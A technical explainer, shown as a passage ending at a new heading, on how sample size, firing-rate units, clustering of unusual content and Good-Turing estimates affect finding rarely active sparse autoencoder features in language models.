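# Choosing probe inputs to find rarely active features in neural networks

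## What does it mean to probe a network for a feature?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, probe a network for a feature to find out what the feature responds to. A feature is one small part of the network's internal computation. Researchers run a chosen set of inputs, called the probe set, through the network and record where the feature becomes active. If it becomes active only on recipes, they may conclude that it represents cooking. The inputs usually come from a corpus, a large body of text such as web pages, books or chat transcripts, and researchers can only observe the feature's response to content that the probe set contains.

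### Tokens, activations and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, or sometimes single bytes. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses a small classifier of news articles in which each list has 768 numbers.

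Reading the entries one at a time mostly fails, even in the many layers where each entry is the output of a single neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. The paper explains such mixtures by proposing that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, giving each property its own direction across many neurons. A feature is meant to be one such direction, and researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder.

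A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations for a token into a longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and large feature values, and the second penalty keeps most values at zero. The full set of learned features is called the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues drew 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.

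The encoder's formula is short. For a token with activations x, the value of feature i is

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is a list of weights as long as x, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the results". The bias b_i is a single number, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose there are only three activations, with weights (1, 2, −1) and a bias of −3. A token with activations (2, 1, 0.5) gives 2 + 2 − 0.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the feature has the value 0.5. A token with activations (1, 0.5, 1) gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 3 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. A feature fires on a token when its value exceeds a stated threshold, usually zero. With a threshold of zero, this feature fires on the first token but not the second. A result of −0.01 would also have become 0, so a value of 0 doesn't show how close the feature came to firing.

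Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature as a detector that activates for a specific concept. Researchers hope features will work this way, but training does not guarantee it. The autoencoder learns from unlabeled activations, so its features start out with only numbers, and researchers name them by probing.

### The usual procedure

The details vary between research groups, but the order of work hardly does.

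1. Draw text from a corpus. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, took 10 million tokens from a public collection of training text and cut them into sequences of 256 tokens. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, made do with 2 million tokens in sequences of 128.
2. Run the network on the text and pass the activations of one layer through the encoder.
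3. Record every firing, with the token, its surroundings and the value.
4. Keep a handful of examples for each feature. The strongest firings nearly always go in, and most groups add weaker or random ones, because the strongest alone can suggest too narrow a meaning. Tian and colleagues keep the ten strongest and five more drawn with a preference for high values. Bricken and colleagues used 49 examples: ten from the top of the range, two from each of twelve lower bands, five random texts, and ten in which the feature's favourite tokens appear in other contexts.
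5. Write a description that fits the examples. A language model now usually does this. Paulo and colleagues showed theirs 40 activating examples per feature, while *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) pairs ten activating phrases with ten non-activating ones. The result is brief, typically 10 to 20 tokens according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and a further automated step can score how well it predicts firings on other text.

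Anyone can see the results of this work on the website Neuronpedia. Each feature's page shows statistics, the strongest examples, often a machine-written explanation, and a box where visitors can test their own text, according to the site's *SAE Features* guide. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe set behind the pages for Gemma 2 2B, a much-studied model, contains 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens.

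One pass over such a probe set covers every feature in the dictionary, so the method takes little compute per feature, but nobody chose the text with any particular feature in mind. A feature that fires too rarely yields too few examples to study. Tian and colleagues exclude any feature with fewer than 15 examples in their 2 million tokens.

### Four questions for one probe set

Researchers put four different questions to the same record of firings, and the record is not equally good at answering them.

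Probing a network for a feature can mean checking whether the feature ever fires. One firing is enough to show that it does, but finding none doesn't prove that it never will, so researchers who call a feature dead have to say how much text they tried. Bricken and colleagues called 168 of their 4,096 features dead because they didn't fire on any of 100 million examples. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it didn't fire in 10 million tokens. A feature that fires once in 50 million tokens could easily count as dead under the second standard but not the first.

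Measuring how often a feature fires requires text drawn at random from the corpus in question, because text chosen to suit the feature would inflate the rate. Bricken and colleagues report typical rates between one token in a thousand and one in a million. In larger dictionaries, low rates follow from the design. The largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues has about 33.5 million features, with fewer than 300 active per token, so the average feature fires on less than one token in 110,000, counting the features that never fired at all.

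The examples on which a feature fires show what it responds to better than their number does. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That 81% measures specificity, the share of firings that fall on the content the feature is said to represent. It does not measure sensitivity, the share of Arabic text on which the feature fires. Tian and colleagues point out that a list of firings cannot reveal sensitivity because it omits the misses. In a random sample, the Arabic feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature fired in exactly those places.

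Testing whether a feature matters to the network's behaviour requires intervening on the activations, not just recording them. An autoencoder learns from activations alone, so it could pick up a pattern in the text that the rest of the network ignores. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution from the activations, let the network finish its computation, and found that its predictions of Arabic characters got worse. They also ran a control that shows why this test is necessary. They shuffled the trained network's weights and fitted a dictionary to the shuffled network. Many of the dictionary's features fired neatly on single tokens such as "span" or "file", and the median feature scored higher on automated description than the median feature from the real network.

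Even when a feature affects the output, its effect may differ in meaning from the inputs that activate it. Liu and colleagues compared the two for 215 features whose inputs and effects they could both describe with some confidence, and found that the meanings were not equivalent in 70.7% of cases. One feature activated on text about tourism, and strengthening it made the model favour place names such as Malibu and Kauai. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that pushes the model towards words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Someone studying that feature with a probe set would find it hard to interpret, even though its effect is clear.

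### The other meaning of "probing"

Much of the literature uses "probing" in a different sense, to mean training a classifier on a network's activations to predict a property of the input. Belinkov (2021) gives this as the standard definition in *Probing Classifiers*. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the approach flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to test whether a layer's activations held information such as syntactic categories or sentence length.

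A researcher who trains a classifier first chooses a property, then collects labelled examples with and without it and looks for a direction in the activations that separates them. With a probe set, the researcher instead starts from an existing direction and looks for the property it corresponds to. The researcher does not need to know that property in advance, but the probe set must contain inputs that have it.

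Some methods combine classifiers with autoencoders. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a method that selects the autoencoder features whose values differ most between positive and negative examples, then trains a classifier on only those features. Finding a feature with a classifier or an autoencoder does not by itself show that the network uses it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) rank claims about features by strength and place a successful classifier near the bottom. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

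### What a firing rate counts

How often a feature fires can be measured in at least three ways, depending on the unit. The rate by token is the share of tokens on which the feature fires. The rate by sequence is the share of sequences (fixed-length stretches of text that the network processes in one piece) in which it fires at least once. The rate by document is the share of documents in which it fires at least once.

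Suppose we cut a corpus of 1,000 documents, each 2,000 tokens long, into 10,000 sequences of 200 tokens. One feature fires on every token of base64, which encodes binary data, such as email attachments, as long strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Five documents contain a base64 block, and each block fills exactly two sequences. Another feature fires once each time a common phrase appears, which happens twice in every document, in two different sequences. Each feature fires 2,000 times.

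| Rate | Base64 feature | Common-phrase feature |
|---|---|---|
| By token | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| By sequence | 0.1% | 20% |
| By document | 0.5% | 100% |

The common phrase is easier to find than the base64, although the two features look equally easy to find from their token rates alone. A single document is enough to find the phrase, but 995 of the 1,000 documents contain no base64.

Published figures for how often a feature fires use different units, often under similar names. Bricken and colleagues report "feature density", the share of tokens on which a feature fires, while Kerrigan and colleagues report "activation rate", the share of articles with at least one such token. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how firings are distributed across tokens. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, converts a rate of 0.40 per token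 into 0.64 per sample for samples with two relevant tokens, since 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. This is correct if the feature fires independently on the two tokens, but if it always fired on both or neither, the rate per sample would stay at 0.40. Features vary a good deal in this respect. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts features that respond to tokens in coherent semantic contexts with others tied to local strings, such as the letters "mk" in mathematical markup.

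A feature's firing rate also depends on the corpus. Paulo and colleagues ran a dictionary of 131,000 features on their 10 million tokens and found that an average of 15% of the features per layer never fired. When they ran the same features on sequences of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, that share fell to 5%. It was 1% on 256-token sequences from the Pile, a public corpus closer to the dictionary's training data.

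Features for the same concept can fire at very different rates. Neuronpedia lists a Gemma 3 27B feature labeled "Base64 encoded strings" with a density of 0.001% on 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens, or roughly 1,200 firings in 122 million tokens. It lists a feature labeled "base64 and hex strings", from a later layer of the same model, with a density of 0.069% on the same chat data, about seventy times as high.

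The firing rate also depends on the threshold. In the small calculation above, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 would have removed the only firing. A higher threshold can also change what the feature appears to mean. Only 25% of the Arabic feature's weakest firings were on Arabic script, compared with 98% of those with a value above 5. Some autoencoders have no fixed threshold and keep only the largest values across a batch of tokens, so whether a feature fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) deals with this by using 5 million tokens to set a threshold for each feature before counting firings.

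Suppose a feature fires only on base64 strings, and a researcher probes for it with a thousand news articles of about 800 tokens each, none of which contains an encoded string. The feature never fires in those 800,000 tokens, so it looks dead, and the researcher has no examples from which to describe it. Ten thousand more articles of the same kind would not change this, although one encoded email attachment would. Sampling from a mixed corpus that includes a few such strings could make the feature fire, and the chance of that depends on how many inputs the researcher draws.

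## How many random inputs does it take to see a rare feature fire?

The chance that a random sample makes a rare feature fire depends on the feature's firing rate in the corpus, p, and the number of inputs in the sample, n. The calculation is short if the draws are independent, meaning that a firing on one input doesn't change the chance of a firing on the next. Documents picked at random from a large corpus are close to independent, but neighbouring tokens are not, because unusual content comes in clumps. A formula that treats every token as a separate draw therefore usually overestimates the chance of seeing the feature fire.

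### The chance of a miss

A feature with rate p stays silent on one input with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance of silence on all n inputs is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation works for small p because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is then very close to −p. With a rate of one in a thousand and 1,000 inputs, the exact value is 0.3677 and the approximation is 0.3679.

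The product np is the average number of firings to expect. In this example it is 1, yet the sample misses the feature more than a third of the time, because samples with two or three firings balance those with none. With two expected firings the chance of a miss falls to 14%, and with three it falls to 5%. A 95% chance of at least one firing therefore takes about

n ≈ 3/p

inputs. The 3 is a rounded 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20. A researcher who wants a 99% chance needs about 4.6/p inputs, and 99.9% takes 6.9/p.

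In a large corpus where 0.5% of documents contain base64, 3/p comes to 600 documents, and the exact formula gives 598. Real features can be much rarer. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature labeled "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" (one half of the diaphragm sits too high) that fired on 159 of 500,000 randomly chosen samples, or 0.03%. A random sample of 1,000 would miss this feature 73% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires about 9,400 samples. It was still among the clearest features in the dictionary, with a description that scored 0.97 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted when the feature fired. The paper found no correlation between how often features fired and how well their descriptions scored.

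### What a silence rules out

Researchers rarely know a feature's rate in advance, but if the feature has not fired on n random inputs, the same formula limits how high its rate can plausibly be. If the rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no firings in n inputs would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which gives 3/n as an upper 95% confidence limit on the probability of an event that has not occurred in n independent trials.

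Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to apply it to their own records when they had seen no adverse events. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The approximation is close even in small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact limit is 14%.

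Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against mistaking an upper limit for an estimate. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an old contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per 1,000, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one, but nobody has a reason to expect that. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior, a statement of what one believes before seeing the data. Their prior centres on the old risk and carries as much weight as 28 earlier patients with 0.042 reactions in total. Adding the 167 new patients gives 0.042 reactions in 195 patients, an estimated risk of about 0.02%, and lowers the 95% limit to 0.11%.

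The answer now depends on the prior, even when the prior is meant to express no opinion. Such priors put the 95% limit for the same 167 patients anywhere from nearly zero to 1.8%. For a silent feature, the rest of the dictionary is the obvious source of prior knowledge. If thousands of other features fired only once or twice in the sample, this one may well be just as rare and have been missed by chance. It is more likely to be dead if every other feature fired thousands of times.

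The upper limit can also mislead a researcher who uses it to plan the next sample. After 10 million tokens without a firing, the highest plausible rate is 3 in 10 million. A second sample of 10 million tokens would catch a feature with that rate 95% of the time, but if the true rate is a tenth of that, it would miss the feature 74% of the time. Winkler and colleagues ran into a similar problem when the newborn daughter of one of them became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the "cautious" rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate made the result less cautious. It put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using their best estimate of the rate.

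### Five sample sizes in use

The 36,864 prompts that Neuronpedia uses for Gemma 2 2B, all drawn from the Pile, contain 4,718,592 tokens. If we treat each token as an independent draw, a sample of this size has about a 1% chance of missing a feature that fires on one token in a million. That chance rises to 62% for a feature that fires on one token in ten million, and to 95% for one in a hundred million.

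Many features are far outside this range. One, labelled "specific numerical values or data points", has a listed density of 0.030%, or about 1,400 firings in a sample of this size.

Other samples are smaller or larger. Neuronpedia lists 24,576 prompts for another kind of dictionary trained on the same model. A test of automated descriptions used 2 million tokens, according to the settings on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) measured the firing rates of their own dictionaries over 100 million tokens of C4, a public collection of web text. The table also includes the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used to test for dead features. All percentages are calculated assuming independence.

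| Sample | Tokens | Chance of missing a rate of 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | Upper limit on the rate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, description test | 2.0 million | 14% | 82% | 98% | 1 in 670,000 |
| Neuronpedia, smaller probe set | 3.1 million | 4% | 73% | 97% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Neuronpedia, larger probe set | 4.7 million | 1% | 62% | 95% | 1 in 1.6 million |
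| Templeton and colleagues | 10 million | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Sun and colleagues | 100 million | practically 0 | under 0.01% | 37% | 1 in 33 million |

A researcher would need 300 million tokens, about 64 times the larger Neuronpedia probe set, to have a 95% chance of seeing a feature fire if it is active on one token in a hundred million.

A sample can in principle grow to include the whole corpus. *Missing data as data* uses burglary reports to show why coverage matters. If 99% of a population report no burglaries, that is much stronger evidence of a burglary-free city than if 10% do. If a researcher runs every document in a corpus and the feature never fires, its rate in that corpus is exactly zero, though it might still fire on other text.

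### When is a feature dead?

Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire on 10 million tokens, and they applied this test to three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Roughly 2% of the features (about 21,000) counted as dead in the dictionary of about 1 million, 35% (about 1.5 million) in the one of about 4 million, and 65% (about 22 million) in the one of about 34 million.

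If a feature stays silent in this test, the rule of three puts its firing rate below about 3 in 10 million tokens, but the rate may not be zero. A feature that fires on average once in 20 million tokens would stay silent in the test 61% of the time, yet it would fire about 50,000 times over a trillion tokens of use.

The 95% applies to a single feature, but the total numbers of active and silent features also limit how many silent ones could have a given rate. Among features with a rate of exactly 3 in 10 million, about 95% would fire in such a sample, or about 19 for each one that stayed silent. Only about 12 million features in the largest dictionary fired at all, so even if every one of them was that rare, at most about 600,000 of the 22 million silent features could have a rate of 3 in 10 million or higher. By the same reasoning, up to about 7 million could have a rate of at least 1 in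 10 million. The other 15 million or so fire more rarely than that or never, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

Evidence suggests that some silent features are truly dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical sparse autoencoders had almost no dead features on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The paper traces feature death to activations that lie far from zero in much the same direction whatever the input. This makes w · x in the encoder's formula mostly a constant. Suppose that constant is −20 for some feature, the part that depends on the input never exceeds 5, and the bias is zero. The sum is always negative, so ReLU turns it into 0 on every input. Features that point against the average activation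 are dead in this way before training begins, although some can revive during training.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) links dead features to the number of independent directions in which activations vary. In the layer 7 residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to), 1.6% of features were dead in a dictionary of 16,384 and 17.1% in one of 65,536. The output of the same layer's attention component, which moves information between tokens, varied in fewer directions, and 84.8% and 94.0% of features were dead in dictionaries of those sizes. Rare content can hardly explain so large a gap within one layer, but it may explain part of the increase with dictionary size, because larger dictionaries tend to include features for rarer concepts.

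Training does not always leave a large share of features dead. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports that at every recorded training step, fewer than 0.025% of features had not fired in the preceding ten million token occurrences.

Some definitions count a feature as dead even if it occasionally fires. Barez and colleagues suggest that a feature with a firing rate below 0.01% may count as dead, and that researchers should adapt this threshold to the case. A feature just below that rate would still fire nearly 1,000 times in 10 million tokens. The Gemma 3 feature labelled "Base64 encoded strings" would be dead by this standard, even though it fired about 1,200 times. The share of dead features can be compared across papers only if the papers used the same test.

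### From one firing to fifteen

Describing a feature takes more than one example, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of collecting the 15 that Tian and colleagues require from 2 million tokens. If firings are rare and independent, the probability of exactly k of them is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Here λ is the expected number of firings, np, and k! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k. For k = 0 the formula reduces to e^(−np), the chance of a miss. Adding the probabilities for k = 0 to 14 and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance of 15 or more firings.

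A feature that fires on about one in 133,000 tokens will fire an average of 15 times in 2 million tokens. At that rate, only 53% of 2-million-token samples contain 15 or more firings. For 95% of samples to contain that many, the average has to be about 22, which corresponds to a rate of about one in 91,000.

| Firing rate | Expected firings in 2 million tokens | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 15 |
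|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 40 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| 1 in 133,000 | 15 | over 99.99% | 53% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 86% | about 4 in a billion |

Features with firing rates between about one in 216,000 and one in 670,000 have at least a 95% chance of firing at least once and at most a 5% chance of producing 15 examples. Most of them will therefore count as alive under any test that looks for features that never fire, but will have too few examples to stay in the study.

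For a 95% chance of at least 15 examples, a sample needs about 22/p inputs, roughly seven times as many as for one. The hemidiaphragm feature would need about 69,000 inputs instead of 9,400.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem, because a rainforest survey almost never records every species and they want to know how many it missed. In *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity*, Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2017) explain that nearly all the information about the number of missed species comes from the species recorded only once or twice. Alan Turing developed the underlying method during the Second World War to estimate the frequencies of rare elements in German ciphers, including elements that had not yet appeared in any intercepted message. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it is now called the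 Good-Turing method.

Applying it to features means running n random documents through the network and counting the documents on which each feature fires at least once. Q1 is the number of features that fired on exactly one document, and Q2 is the number that fired on exactly two. For example, 10,000 documents might give Q1 = 2,000 and Q2 = 800.

How many new features should the next document reveal? Imagine that it has already joined the sample, making 10,001 documents in random order. The last document reveals a new feature only if that feature fires on it and on no other. About 2,000 features fire on exactly one document, and each of those documents is equally likely to be the last, so the last one should reveal about 2,000/10,001 of them. The general estimate is

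new features in the next document ≈ Q1/n

which here gives 0.2, or one new feature for every five documents.

In Turing's setting, each draw showed a single species, so the corresponding fraction was a probability. A document can activate thousands of features at once, so Q1/n is an average number of features and can exceed 1. For this second setting, *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) proves guarantees on the accuracy of an estimator with the same form as Turing's. It also shows that the estimator can be read as an empirical Bayes estimate, which learns its prior from the data. In that respect, the estimator does what Winkler and colleagues demand, which is to use what researchers already know, since the prior comes from the other features in the dictionary.

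Estimating the total number of unseen features takes one more step, which Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, derive as follows. The same reasoning about the last document applies to features that have fired on one document so far. About 2 × Q2/n of them, here 0.16, should fire again on the next. Divided among 2,000 features, that is a rate of 0.00008 each, or one document in 12,500. The obvious guess would have been one in 10,000, but many features that fired once were lucky to fire at all. Features that have not fired are presumably no more common than those that fired once. If the unseen features together produce 0.2 new firings per document, and each contributes at most 0.00008 on average, there must be at least 0.2/0.00008 = 2,500 of them. In general,

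unseen features ≥ about Q1²/(2 × Q2)

and 2,000²/(2 × 800) is again 2,500. The formula that Chao and Colwell give for sampling error puts a 95% interval of roughly 2,220 to 2,810 around this figure. The interval covers only the noise in Q1 and Q2, and the true number of unseen features may lie far above it.

Their formulas also show how quickly the returns diminish. A second batch of 10,000 documents should reveal about 1,380 of the 2,500 features, compared with 2,000 if new ones kept appearing at 0.2 per document. Finding 90% of the 2,500 would take about 29,000 documents beyond the first 10,000. Under their method, the search is complete once every feature found has fired on at least two documents, which would take about 137,000 documents beyond the first 10,000.

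Unlike ecologists, who do not know how many species a forest contains, interpretability researchers know the size of their dictionary. If 10,000 of its 32,768 features stayed silent, they only need to estimate how many of those 10,000 can fire on this corpus. The result of 2,500 means that at least about a quarter of them probably can, so it would be a mistake to call them all dead. Features that can never fire add nothing to Q1 or Q2, so they do not affect the estimate. If the estimate came out above 10,000, something would be wrong with the assumptions.

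The estimate assumes that unseen features fire at about the same rate as those that fired once, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Chao and Colwell note that the estimate is nearly unbiased when the assumption holds and only a lower bound when it does not. That bound can be far below the true number. Suppose the dictionary contained another 10,000 features, each firing on one document in ten million. About ten of them would fire in the sample, raising Q1 from 2,000 to 2,010 and leaving Q2 practically unchanged. The estimate would rise only from 2,500 to 2,525, although there would be nearly 10,000 more unseen features.

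Faint accidental firings cause the opposite error. If the threshold is zero, a feature with a slightly positive value on one unrelated document counts towards Q1 and raises the estimate. Repeating the count with a higher threshold would show how much of Q1 depends on such values.

The method also assumes that the documents are independent draws. Counting documents instead of tokens removes the effect of clumps inside a document, but it does not help when many documents from the same website share unusual content. A rare feature that fires on one of them tends to fire on several, so fewer features end up in Q1 and the estimate is too low. The estimate applies only to the corpus the documents came from, so it leaves out any feature that fires only on content missing from that corpus, such as base64 in a collection of news articles.

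## Why is unusual content so easy for a random sample to miss?

A feature for base64 or DNA tends to fire hundreds of times in a few documents and never in the rest. This clustering can make the chance of missing the feature over a hundred times higher than the formula for independent draws gives. Many corpora also contain far less of this content than the raw web because their creators filter it out.

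### What makes content structurally distinct

Content is structurally distinct when its tokens appear in sequences that almost never occur in ordinary prose. The difference can be in the characters, as in another script, a genetic sequence or an encoded string, or in the layout, as in tables, source code and web markup. Chat transcripts differ partly because they have markers around each message and around tool calls, which are structured text that a model writes to run an outside program. Very long documents also count because they can contain text that depends on something 50,000 tokens earlier, which a short page cannot.

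Token length is a rough measure of how unusual a text is. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives common strings their own tokens and breaks unusual ones into smaller pieces. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) ran GPT-2's tokenizer on the 22 parts of their corpus. The parts with the shortest tokens were mostly source code, mathematics and scientific papers full of typesetting commands, along with the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages.

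Unusual content usually comes in long stretches. For example, a feature that responds to code can fire on most of a program. Even a feature for a common word can be concentrated in certain documents. One of the larger dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing does not fire in documents without mathematics.

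### Arabic, DNA and base64

Bricken and colleagues studied several such features in their one-layer model from 2023. They built an automatic test for each kind of content. The DNA test, for example, compares a string's probability under random draws of the letters A, T, C and G with its probability under the token frequencies of the whole corpus. The researchers calculated the correlation between each test and its feature, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

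The model was trained on the Pile, which Gao and colleagues estimate to be 97.4% English. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of tokens. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and Arabic script was 0.74. It was not higher partly because the tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first.

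The DNA feature had a correlation of 0.8 with the test for DNA, and the feature was right in most of the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues examined. For example, it fired on "TGG AGT", which the test missed because of the space. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. The feature sometimes does not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature.

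The correlation for base64 was just 0.38, mostly because the test also picked up hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. The paper gives a frequency only for Arabic text, so readers can't work out from it how much text a random search for the DNA or base64 feature would need.

Larger dictionaries make the problem worse because they split rare content among more features. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responds mostly to letters, another mostly to single digits, and the third to base64 that encodes plain text. A photograph encoded in base64 would probably activate the first two but not the third.

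### One document in 100,000

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a feature fires 500 times in one document and nowhere else. Its average rate is 5 firings per million tokens. A sample of a million independently drawn tokens would contain five firings on average and miss the feature 0.7% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 whole documents also contains a million tokens, but it would miss the feature 99% of the time because it includes only 1% of the documents.

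The average is still five firings per sample, but 99 samples in 100 have no firings and one has 500. A researcher who estimates the firing rate from a single sample will therefore get either zero or 100 times the true rate.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, who tend to give similar answers. They measure the loss of information with the design effect:

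design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tokens drawn from each document, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar tokens from the same document are. It is 0 if a firing on one token doesn't help predict firings on the others, and 1 if the feature fires on either all of a document's tokens or none. Dividing the total number of tokens by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tokens that would estimate the firing rate equally well.

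In the example, m is 1,000. When the feature fires on one token, it also fires on 499 of the other 999 tokens in that document, so ρ is about 0.4995. The exact ρ also corrects for the share expected by chance, but that is only 5 in a million. The design effect is then 1 + 999 × 0.4995, or about 500, so the million tokens are equivalent to only about 2,000 independent ones. With 2,000 tokens and a rate of 5 in a million, the formula for independent draws gives a 99% chance of a miss, which matches the direct count.

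The match holds only if the firings come in clumps of the same size. If we add 500 documents in which the feature fires once each, 501 documents contain a firing, and 1,000 random documents miss all of them only 0.7% of the time. The design effect would suggest a 96% chance of a miss, because it falls to about 250 and gives an effective sample of about 4,000 tokens. This estimate is far too high because the design effect describes the error in an estimated rate, and a few large clumps can dominate that error even when the feature is easy to find. The rate by document is safer for estimating the chance of a miss.

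### Short excerpts or whole documents?

A researcher with a budget of a million tokens can sample more documents by taking fewer tokens from each. Suppose the 500 firings are consecutive, and we cut every document into equal pieces so that the run of firings exactly fills one or more of them. The table compares four ways of drawing a million tokens at random from this corpus.

| Sample | Pieces in the corpus with a firing | Effective tokens | Chance of a miss |
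|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 whole documents | 1 | 2,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 pieces of 100 tokens | 5 | 10,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 pieces of 10 tokens | 50 | 100,000 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 single tokens | 500 | 1,000,000 | 0.7% |

Each sample contains 1% of the corpus, so each piece has a 99% chance of being left out. If a feature fires on k pieces, the chance that a sample misses all of them is about 0.99^k.

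Very short pieces can fail to activate a feature, because a language model computes a token's activations from the tokens before it as well. A ten-token piece of DNA might end before the DNA feature starts firing. When Tian and colleagues shortened their examples to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, many features no longer fired on their own examples. They dropped every feature for which fewer than 90% of the shortened examples still activated it, which excluded an average of 36% of features across 112 smaller dictionaries. For larger dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the share ranged from 51% with 65,000 features to 79% with a million.

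One can also run long texts through the network and keep only some of the tokens. To train their autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues took activations from 250 tokens in each text and shuffled them together. This saves storage but hardly any computation, and there is little reason to discard tokens the network has already processed when searching for firings. Sequences of one or two hundred tokens, each from a different document, are a sensible compromise for many features, though they will miss features that need more preceding text.

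### Clumps in a real corpus

In the Pile, a part's share of the text can differ widely from its share of the documents. Gao and colleagues list each part's total size and average document size, and dividing the first by the second gives the number of documents. Some parts are repeated in the corpus, and the shares below count those repeats.

| Part of the Pile | Share of text | Average document | Share of documents | Chance that 1,000 random documents miss it |
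|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (source code) | 7.59% | 5 KiB | 8.5% | practically 0 |
| Project Gutenberg (older books) | 2.17% | 399 KiB | 0.03% | 73% |
| Ubuntu IRC (chat logs) | 0.88% | 545 KiB | 0.01% | 91% |
| European Parliament | 0.73% | 69 KiB | 0.06% | 53% |
| Enron emails | 0.14% | 2 KiB | 0.47% | 1% |

The chat logs, from channels about the Ubuntu operating system, contain six times as much text as the Enron emails. Yet 1,000 random documents will usually miss the logs and almost always include an email. Bricken and colleagues found several features related to such logs, and a researcher who samples whole documents could easily miss those features.

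Cutting the whole corpus into short sequences and shuffling them solves this particular problem. The logs then make up 0.88% of the sequences, so a random sample of a thousand would almost never miss them. Keeping only the first 128 tokens of each document does not help, because the logs remain at one sequence in about 10,500. It also discards more than 99.9% of an average log of roughly 160,000 tokens, so a feature that responds to something later in the log cannot fire.

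### What disappears before sampling begins

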